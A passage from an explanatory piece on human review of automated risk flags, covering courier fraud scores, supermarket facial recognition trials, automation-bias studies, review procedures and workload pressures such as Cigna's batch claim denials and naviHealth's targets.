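The cheats that the software misses are also invisible. At the threshold of 80 there are 100 of them, and they appear in the records as honest because nobody examines couriers without flags. A platform that counts only confirmed flags as fraud will conclude that it catches all fraud. If it then trains the next version of the software on its reviewers' decisions, any wrong blocks they confirmed will be labelled as fraud, and the software will learn to repeat them.

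The platform could get the missing outcomes from a random sample of people it leaves unrestricted. For part of the sample, it could pick one in 20 flagged couriers at random, leave their accounts open and see what happens. That is about 120 people a month, of whom about 20 should turn out to be cheats. The estimate of p would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points after one month and about two after a year. The choice has to be random because reviewers would pick couriers who looked honest. Leaving accounts open would be reckless when the platform suspects violence or a stolen account.

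The other part of the sample would come from couriers without flags, to find out how many cheats the software misses. Only about one in 1,000 of these couriers is a cheat, so reviewing 1,000 would take 250 hours and find one cheat on average, and more than a third of the time it would find none. The platform would learn faster by concentrating on scores just under the threshold. The 4,055 couriers who score between 70 and 80 include 75 cheats, so reviewing 400 of them would take 100 hours and find about seven. The platform should still check some couriers with very low scores, or it will never discover a kind of fraud that the software doesn't detect at all.

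### Facial recognition in New Zealand's supermarkets

The base rate is much lower when a system checks everyone who walks into a shop. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket co-operative, tried facial recognition in 25 of its stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The system compared each visitor's face with the store's own watchlist of past offenders and their accomplices. Scoop's *Privacy Commissioner To Keep A Close Eye On Foodstuffs North Island* (2024) reports that New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, had asked the company for evidence that the technology was justified. He ran an inquiry alongside the trial.

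Foodstuffs North Island's system at first sent an alert when it rated a match at 90% or more. During the trial the company raised the threshold to 92.5%, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner counts among the main safeguards. The company required two specially trained employees to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. Stores did not share watchlists, and staff could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable.

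The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 scans, many of them of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches. The 534 unconfirmed alerts were 31% of all alerts but only about one in 423,000 scans. When hardly anyone who comes in is on the list, wrong flags can be a large share of alerts even if they are a tiny share of scans.

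The same totals show why a match rating of 90% should not be read as a 90% chance that the person is the offender. If it were, at least 90% of the alerts should have been correct, but staff confirmed only 69%. Some of the other 31% may also have been correct, but it would take hundreds of them to account for the difference.

Reviewers in this trial had enough time, since each store had about 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days. Staff still misidentified nine people, and interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets* reports that the true number may be higher because of gaps in the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre adds that staff approached all nine and asked two to leave.

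A high threshold leaves reviewers time for judgement, but they also need adequate images, and a second reviewer adds little protection if both look at the same bad picture. According to interest.co.nz, reviewers' handheld devices in the Foodstuffs trial showed extreme close-ups of faces, without hair or clothing, which made it harder to find the right person in the shop. Some watchlist photographs were also poor. Sagen notes in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that the inquiry listed the failure to check for poor photographs before the trial among four factors behind one serious misidentification.

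Te Ani Solomon, from Rotorua, was one of the people wrongly removed. Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Māori digital issues, told Te Ao Māori News (*Māori leaders question Bunnings' facial recognition rollout*, 2026) that her photograph went to Australia, where people checked it and misidentified her again. His account is hard to reconcile with a check by two employees in the store, but in both versions people looked at the match before she had to leave.

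The count of mistakes rose as more people examined the records. In September 2024 the company reported one misidentification and four customers whom staff could identify only by speaking to them, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* (2024). The inquiry found nine misidentifications. Sagen, who opposes the technology, cites the inquiry's estimate of up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the two-person check or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. She adds 104 cases with incomplete notes and counts 117 failures in total.

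Missing notes don't prove a mistake, so 117 is an upper limit, but it is fair to criticize the company for being unable to rule that number out. RNZ (2024) reports that staff approached the flagged person after about half of the alerts, or roughly 870 times. Nine mistakes would be about 1% of those approaches and 117 would be about 13%, although in 73 of the unclear cases the notes don't show whether staff approached anyone.

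The independent evaluator, Scarlatti, estimated that the technology reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents. Scarlatti's director attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people. If that estimate is right, the serious incidents prevented far outnumber the nine known misidentifications. But Sagen points out that the stores without the technology stopped reporting regularly, which undermined the comparison with them. The estimate therefore relies on changes over time, which could have other causes. She also quotes the evaluator's judgement that facial recognition probably made false approaches more likely.

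The Commissioner concluded in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high, because the cameras collected every visitor's face, but found that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The finding covers only the trial as Foodstuffs ran it. He could not be fully confident that the software treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, because it had not been trained on New Zealand's population. He said stores must have people check each alert before acting on it, and he expected the company to monitor how skin tone affects accuracy. Consumer NZ had earlier criticised the company, in *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, for keeping the system running without gathering any evidence on racial discrimination.

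The Commissioner recommended a threshold of at least 92.5%, and possibly 94%, for permanent use, along with larger images and refresher training. A higher threshold should mean fewer wrong alerts, but it also lets more people on the watchlist pass unnoticed. His summary gives no figure for these misses, so it is hard to tell how much the change from 90% to 92.5% increased them.

Warner, a privacy consultant, stressed in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the finding was "not a green light" for other shops. Even so, by early 2026, Foodstuffs' two companies were using facial recognition permanently in 28 supermarkets, and the hardware chain Bunnings was preparing a trial with a 93% threshold, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. Bunnings told Te Ao Māori News that two of its own employees would check each match.

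### A correct alert and the wrong customer

On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a Sainsbury's supermarket in East Dulwich, London, and was waiting for someone to approve an alcohol purchase. Two managers told him that they could not serve him because of an incident earlier that week, and a member of staff said that the cameras had flagged him. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reports that Sainsbury's apologised the next day and suspended the Facewatch system in that store.

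Facewatch, which supplies the system, said it had sent "a correct alert" and the store had mishandled it. Sainsbury's also blamed human error, adding that the system is 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager reviews every match. Neither company explained in its statement whom the alert was about. Arnold says he looked back from the entrance and saw his own face circled in red on a monitor, according to LBC's *Sainsbury's suspends facial recognition technology at south London branch*. The software may have matched him wrongly, or staff may have linked him to someone else's alert.

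The 99.98% figure doesn't help decide between them. International Business Times UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that it covers two algorithms and a human check, up to when the alert reaches the shop worker's device. If the alert was correct, the figure excludes what happened to Arnold. It also excludes the case of Warren Rajah, whom staff ordered out of another London branch in January although he had never been on the database.

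The number of wrong alerts also depends on whether the 0.02% is a share of alerts or of faces scanned. Facewatch sent British retailers 297,433 alerts between January and June 2026. If 0.02% of alerts are wrong, about 60 of those were. If the figure means 0.02% of faces scanned, the number would be far larger. In the New Zealand trial, that rate would have produced about 45,000 wrong alerts, but the system there sent only 1,742 alerts in total.

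*Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) quotes the campaign group's Silkie Carlo, who calls serious mistakes inevitable when a retailer checks so many people. She is right that some will happen, but a store can't judge from the number of checks alone whether its process is good enough. It would have to record how many people its staff approach and how many of those are the wrong person. Sainsbury's planned to add the system to about 150 more stores before Christmas, with the same final check by store staff.

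## Reviewing a flagged case

Sainsbury's has a trained manager review every match, and its staff still refused service to the wrong customer. An instruction to check each flag does not specify what the reviewer should look at, in what order, or how far to trust the score.

For the courier's 4.4 km ride, the review could go like this:

1. Read the incident record: the route, the times, the map and the rule that produced the label.
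2. Write down a provisional view before seeing the score.
3. Look for what the software could not know, such as road closures.
4. Hear the courier, or at least read the courier's own account.
5. Decide whether to suspend the account, choose a milder measure or do nothing.
6. Write reasons that would still hold up if someone deleted the score from them.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Some comes from officials deciding real cases and some from volunteers recruited online. None of the studies below tests the whole sequence.

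### Starting with the record

The best evidence for reading the record comes from a software fault. Call workers at the county-run child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

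For a time the tool used wrong inputs, often zeros where the county's records had other values, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, before and after the tool came into use.

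Call workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of the ones it had mislabelled. The 66% includes the mislabelled reports, so the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled reports was somewhat wider than nine points. Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated reports with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

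Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a *commission error* is acting on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. The call workers avoided many omission errors but fewer commission errors, which are the kind that hurt a wrongly flagged courier. Not every investigation of a mislabelled report was a mistake, though, since the caller may have described something alarming.

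The workers could do this without noticing the fault, because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still showed the correct history. A judgement based on those sources would tend to agree with the correct score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access helped, along with time to use it and the workers' experience of deciding without a score. They aren't sure that people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The study is also retrospective, and most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

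The platform's reviewer needs sources that don't depend on the scoring software. If the reviewer checks the detour on the same outdated map that the software used, the closed bridge will still appear open.

### Forming a view before seeing the score

A score can shift a reviewer's judgment towards it even when the reviewer intends to judge independently. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) measured this effect in June 2018 with 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. One group of participants also saw a risk score.

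To measure the score's influence on the estimates for one defendant, Green and Chen used

I = (t − c) ÷ (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people who didn't see the score, t is the average of those who did, and r is the score itself. If people guess 30% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it guess 42%, then I is 0.6. A value of 0 means that they ignored the score, and 1 means that they copied it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

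The score made participants more accurate. Those without it gave 17.7% of the harmless defendants a risk above 50%, compared with 14.8% for those who had it. The score alone put only 10.1% above 50%, so participants lost much of its advantage when they adjusted it.

The study gives little support for forming a view first, although the preceding point seems to favour it. Of the 156 participants who described their method, 79 started from the score and adjusted it, while 58 made their own judgement and then took the score into account. The two groups were equally accurate. The ten who followed the score without adjusting it did best, and the nine who ignored it did worst. These comparisons are weak because participants chose their own methods. The profiles also gave them almost no new information, adding only the defendant's race and gender to the five facts behind the score.

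In medicine, the reviewer can have a fact to discover, such as whether a ligament is torn. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, which shows that clinicians sometimes follow a wrong suggestion even with the scan in front of them. It doesn't show that the software did harm, because the figure is a share of the errors, not of the scans. If clinicians made 100 errors without the software and 40 with it, 18 of them from following its wrong suggestions, automation bias would explain 45% of the remaining errors even though the software had prevented most of the original ones.

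The better reason to have reviewers record a provisional view before seeing the score is that the record shows when the score changed their decision. If a reviewer writes "no sign of fraud, bridge closed" and changes it to "suspend" after seeing the score of 83, the platform knows that the score decided the case and can ask why. Without the first entry, the file would contain only a suspension with a human signature. Writing one sentence takes less than a minute, so the step is worth including even though the evidence that it improves accuracy is limited.

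### Looking for what the software could not know

Reviewers can also know things the software doesn't and still make worse decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and the judges could overrule it for any reason. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that they overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

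A fair comparison between judge and algorithm has to hold the number of restrictions constant, because suspending fewer people can reduce mistakes even when they are chosen at random. Confirming all 2,390 of the platform's flags would suspend 1,990 honest couriers. If a reviewer tossed a coin for each flag and lifted half the suspensions, about 995 honest couriers would stay suspended and 200 cheats would go free, so total mistakes would fall from 1,990 to 1,195. The platform could reduce suspensions more intelligently by raising its threshold.

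Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Detained defendants can't miss a court date, so the researchers had to estimate how many would have missed one if released. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, the more lenient judges' cases helped them estimate this for people whom stricter judges detained.

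At the same release rate, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 journal version.

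The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of a judge's skill. They differed in how they used private information, meaning anything the judge knew that the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

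The worse judges also released fewer people after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In NBER's chart, the drop reaches about 12 percentage points. A reviewer at the platform could easily become stricter in the same way after a morning of real fraud.

So the reviewer needs facts that help distinguish honest couriers from dishonest ones, and many facts the software lacks don't do this. In the earlier example, about five honest couriers are flagged for every dishonest one. Suppose the reviewer finds a road closure on the route in 30% of the honest cases and 3% of the dishonest ones. A closure then raises the odds in the courier's favour from five to one to about 50 to one, and the chance of fraud drops from 16.7% to about 2%. If 60% of both groups write polite messages to support, a polite message leaves the odds at five to one,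 even if it impresses the reviewer.

The platform can give reviewers a short list of such facts for each type of flag, with space to add an unexpected one. For a detour, the list would include road closures, other couriers' routes, the customer's messages and whether the longer distance raised the courier's pay.

### Hearing the courier

There is least evidence on whether hearing from the person improves the decision. In the bail study, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The study can't show whether the judges would have decided better if they had listened. Ji observes that research on human oversight usually focuses more on the professional who uses the system than on the person being judged, which may partly explain the gap.

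The reason to hear the courier is therefore the information they can give the reviewer. A specific question works better for this than an invitation to comment. The courier can answer "Why did you cross at the north bridge at 18:50?" with something the reviewer can check, while "Do you have anything to say about suspected fraud?" is more likely to lead to a denial. Someone riding a bike may not answer for an hour, so the reviewer shouldn't treat silence as an admission.

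Hearing people's explanations also creates a risk of prejudice. A call reveals an accent, and a name or photograph may reveal ethnic origin. A written answer with the name removed gives the reviewer the explanation with fewer of these cues, but couriers who write badly should be able to speak instead.

### Deciding and giving reasons

When reviewers see the score beside their own view, they may follow it only when it suits them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), call this "selective adherence" and distinguish it from automation bias. For example, a reviewer might accept a high score for a courier with a foreign name but look for excuses when someone more familiar has the same score.

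Green and Chen found this pattern. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Part of the difference arose because they counted prior convictions again when the score already included them. A reviewer at the platform would make the same mistake by reading a score of 83 and then treating two earlier flags in the courier's history as extra evidence.

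The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a biased AI or one designed to be fair. They found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased, and tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own leanings. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

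In an earlier account of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2024) says the overseers "largely ignored" the advice. This may be consistent with the 55% figure, because if each decision was a choice between two candidates, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. In either description, the professionals did not reject the bad advice and keep the good. An organisation that saw only the 55% figure might well have concluded that its staff were thinking for themselves.

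The wording of the software's output also affects reviewers' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The platform can show the reviewer a score of 83 without adding "suspend" or preselecting that button.

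A score can also change what the reviewer is trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions have to balance reducing risk against other goals, so better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. A fraud score measures only the risk to the platform. It does not account for the courier's rent or the option of holding back the disputed pay.

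The reviewer should therefore ask whether the record would justify the suspension if the score didn't exist. If the answer is no but the score of 83 still seems worrying, the reviewer has to find the fact behind it. Perhaps the courier has taken the same detour on nine of the last ten orders to that address. The reviewer should include that fact in the reasons so the courier can answer it. If nobody can find such a fact, the reviewer shouldn't suspend the account.

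"High fraud score and unusual route" is a poor reason because it gives the courier nothing to dispute. A usable reason would read: "The route was 1.4 km longer than the shortest one, and the city listed no closures. Six other couriers took the short route within the hour. The courier made the same detour on nine of the last ten orders. The courier was asked for an explanation at 19:10 and gave none by the deadline."

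This research offers little direct evidence that written reasons improve decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which making people socially accountable reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. These judges had reason to fear releasing someone who then committed a crime more than jailing someone harmless. So whoever reads the platform's written reasons should examine wrongful suspensions as closely as missed fraud.

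### Why the studies seem to disagree

The call workers corrected some of the software's errors, but most of the judges introduced new ones. One explanation is that review helps when the reviewer has information the score lacks and time to use it, and hurts when the reviewer adds only noise or prejudice.

In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants who lacked useful information beyond biased recommendations largely reproduced the bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how they chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations that the researchers had made racially biased. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, a vendor's summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reports 528 participants. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants who distrusted the recommendations had no other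 basis in the applications for choosing among them.

| Decisions | What the reviewer could add | Result | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare reports | The call and correct county records | Workers departed more often from wrong labels | Yes, though experience may also have mattered |
| Bail, by judges | Details of the charge, notes on health and threats | 10% beat the algorithm and 90% did worse | Only in part, since all the judges got the same kind of report |
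| Bail predictions, by laypeople | Race and gender | Less accurate than the score alone | Yes |
| Hiring and lending | Professional judgement, but also gender bias | People followed fair and biased advice equally often | Yes for prejudice; it says little about information |
| Choosing job applicants | Almost nothing, as credentials were equal | Choices reproduced the AI's bias | Yes |
| Knee scans | Their own reading of the scan | Automation bias caused 45.5% of errors made with AI | Only in part, since the evidence was available |

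The bail judges and the clinicians show that a reviewer who is given information still has to look at it and tell which parts matter. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position in its framework for oversight, in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work.

Reviewers may also lack motivation. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less incentive to make an effort as an AI becomes more accurate, so they can perform worse with a better algorithm. Aghion and Tirole's model has the same mechanism, which would explain why a clinician might glance at a scan without reading it properly.

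The closest thing to a direct test of the information half comes from radiology. Angelova and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2023), who found that giving professional radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the case.

The evidence on time is less direct. Green and Chen's participants spent an average of 20 minutes on the task, or at most 48 seconds on each of the 25 defendants. The median was 12 minutes, or less than half a minute each. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline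 cases and the AI's known weaknesses. That is sensible for grading, but a platform can't skip a courier's case just because it isn't borderline, so it has to send its reviewers fewer cases.

These studies are also getting old. The child welfare decisions date from 2015 to 2017, the online experiment from 2018 and the bail decisions from 2016 to 2020. The Joint Research Centre's results appeared in January 2025, but its researchers had described the experiment by March 2024. The later results have not overturned the earlier ones, though they mostly concern systems that give a score or a short recommendation. A system that also writes a fluent argument for suspending the courier might sway reviewers more.

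### Comparing the remedies

Improving how a risk score is displayed may not be enough to fix these problems. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested several ways of presenting and using a risk score, and some improved performance. But under every condition, participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's, didn't rely on the score more when it performed better, and showed bias in how they used it. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on the pair's bail and lending experiments, adds that seeing scores made people more averse to risk. The participants weren't trained reviewers with a case file, so the results may not fully apply to people who are.

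**Hiding the score at first** is easy and creates the trace described above, but it is useless if the reviewer has nothing else to read.

**Showing uncertainty** can keep reviewers from mistaking the score for a probability. A score of 83 out of 100 looks like an 83% chance of fraud, but in the staffing example only about 17 of every 100 flags are right. Showing reviewers the second figure, ideally for couriers with similar scores, would correct their initial estimate. They are unlikely to work it out themselves. Green and Chen's participants rated the score's accuracy after 25 cases, and their ratings had no significant relationship with its actual performance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on a system varied with its stated accuracy, so telling reviewers the rate should have some effect. But the rate doesn't show which flags are wrong, so reviewers who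 know only that most are wrong might lift more of them indiscriminately, including the right ones.

**Explanations** could help reviewers identify wrong scores, but they can also make review worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct, and other work in which explanations misled users. The Allegheny tool did not display its inputs. If it had, workers might have noticed the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against another source. For example, a reviewer can check "compared with the city map of 1 March" against that map, but "unusual movement pattern" only restates the suspicion.

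**A second reviewer** costs more, and the benefit depends on that person judging cases independently of the first. If a careful reviewer lifts 80% of the 1,990 wrong flags and mistakenly lifts 5% of the 400 right ones, 778 suspensions remain, of which 398 are wrong. If an equally skilled second reviewer then examines only those 778 cases, without seeing the first decision, about 80 honest couriers and 361 of the 400 cheats remain suspended. At 15 minutes per case, the second review takes about 195 more hours a month, or 1.3 extra reviewers.

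If the second reviewer sees the first decision and simply agrees with it half the time, about 239 honest couriers stay suspended. The figure of 80 is the best case because it assumes that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, and they won't be if both use the same outdated map. The second reviewer should at least start from the incident record, and it may help if they come from a different team.

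**Training on known errors** has a good rationale but little direct evidence. The call workers' experience without a score may have helped them, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm omits. The platform could show new reviewers past flags that were wrong because of closed bridges, faulty satellite positions or customers who moved the meeting point. It should also show them correct flags, because training on errors alone could lead reviewers to lift every flag. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe *algorithm aversion*, the opposite of automation bias, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are.

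Training should also not rely on reviewers' confidence. In Green and Chen's online experiment, more confident participants were less accurate. Reviewers need to learn the true outcomes of their past cases, and the platform can later check reviewers' accuracy with seeded cases.

A platform with a limited budget should first pay for independent records and enough time for reviewers to read them, because the other remedies depend on both. Once those are in place, having reviewers record a provisional view and showing them the actual share of flags that are correct costs almost nothing. A second reviewer is worth paying for when the case involves a long suspension or exclusion, because wrongly confirming a flag can cost a courier months of income.

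## Pressures that turn review into approval

In the platform's example, a careful review takes about 15 minutes per flag. Reviewers can stop reviewing this carefully even if no manager forbids it. They will start to approve the flags they receive if they get too many cases, have a target that depends on the score, or must fill in a form whenever they disagree with the software. For them, this is often sensible. The right remedy depends on the pressure, since extra time doesn't help a reviewer who faces discipline for using it.

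### Too many cases

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, checks some bills with a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for the billed test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

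At that speed, the reviews took about 100 hours in total. At 15 minutes per claim, they would have taken 75,000 hours, or 250 full-time reviewers for the two months. Training and goodwill could not have closed that gap. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in the two months.

Cost explains why Cigna didn't hire the 250. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay small bills. Signing refusals in batches removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost, so the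 refusals would save money only if nobody read the files.

Cigna calls the coverage a gross mischaracterization. It says it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. It also says that patients have already had the treatment, that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that most patients pay nothing extra. According to Cigna, the savings go to its clients, its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, and the software only matches codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* also reports that, according to Cigna, a physician individually reviews each claim that doesn't match, with no more than 50 arriving at a time.

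The 94% is compatible with the 300,000 refusals. If 6% of claims fail to match, 300,000 refusals imply about five million claims in two months, which is possible for an insurer of Cigna's size. But the 94% describes the claims the software paid, and the dispute is about what the doctors did with the others. If a batch of 50 takes ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor said, a limit of 50 is a weak safeguard.

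Cigna has a better argument for the code matching itself, because a missing code is a matter of fact and software could reasonably return the bill for correction. But in its letters, Cigna made a claim about medical need. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter with a doctor's signature refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The test had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified.

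In March 2025, a California judge let part of a class action over PxDx proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Morbey and Nicholson (2026), lawyers for the two sides, report in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The trial is set for 30 November 2027, so the court has yet to decide whether a signature of this kind counts as a review.

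Organizations can protect review time by limiting cases per reviewer, based on timed reviews, and by using software that doesn't allow batch approval. Lowering the threshold without adding reviewers reduces the time available for each case. Protecting that time requires either more staff or fewer restrictions, and fewer restrictions can cost less. If a review costs $300, reviewing 17,800 nerve tests costs over $5 million a year, while paying for the tests costs $2.4 million. A minimum time per case is a weaker remedy because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

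### Employers who read only the best applications

Recruiters also face large numbers of applications. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence from more than 30 British employers, gathered between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding is that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, although most of those the ICO spoke to believed their software only supported a human's decision.

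The hiring software typically gave each applicant a suitability score, and a hiring manager chose from a list. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the scores are red, amber and green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The manager's review of the green candidates may still be meaningful human involvement.

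These managers gave their attention to the people they were likely to accept and left the refusals to the score, which is the opposite of what California's health insurance rule requires.

Employers understandably struggle to read every application when they receive thousands. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 places. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours, while reading the top 500 would take 42. The ICO found that the tension between efficiency and human involvement was most noticeable when employers rejected people. Many employers didn't think they were automating decisions, so they hadn't set up the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions, though many had a general procedure for contesting a rejection.

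The employers volunteered, and the ICO neither audited them nor examined whether any applicant came to harm, so the findings don't establish how common the practice is. But they give a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight, because the manager who glanced at the red candidates could truthfully have reported checking the output. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

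The ICO says employers can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The second option is cheaper and much better than a nominal review, but employers should still have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications. Reading 300 would take 25 hours and would show whether the score was screening out people worth interviewing.

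### Targets tied to the score

Case managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, described a problem that more time would not have solved. The subsidiary managed nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, taxpayer-funded plans mainly for older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care each patient would need by comparing them with a database of six million other patients. Case managers gathered the medical records and either pressed for more care or recommended ending payment. A physician made the final decision.

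Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents showing that in 2022 naviHealth expected case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days its software projected. In 2023 the company narrowed the target to less than 1%, calculated across all of a manager's patients. If the software projected 17 days for each of ten patients, the manager had a margin of 1.7 days on a total of 170. One patient who needed two more days would exceed the margin for all ten, unless another patient left early.

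The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who deteriorated after four days would have helped the manager meet it.

Former case managers said they could be disciplined for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. Another had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week. This pressure could affect the physicians who made the final decisions even if they had no target of their own, because they depended on case managers to ask for more care. If a case manager was afraid to ask, the physician had no request to review.

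UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth used the tool to refuse care or gave employees incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look into the reasons. But whatever supervisors intend, case managers who expect to be questioned every month about missing the target have a reason to meet it.

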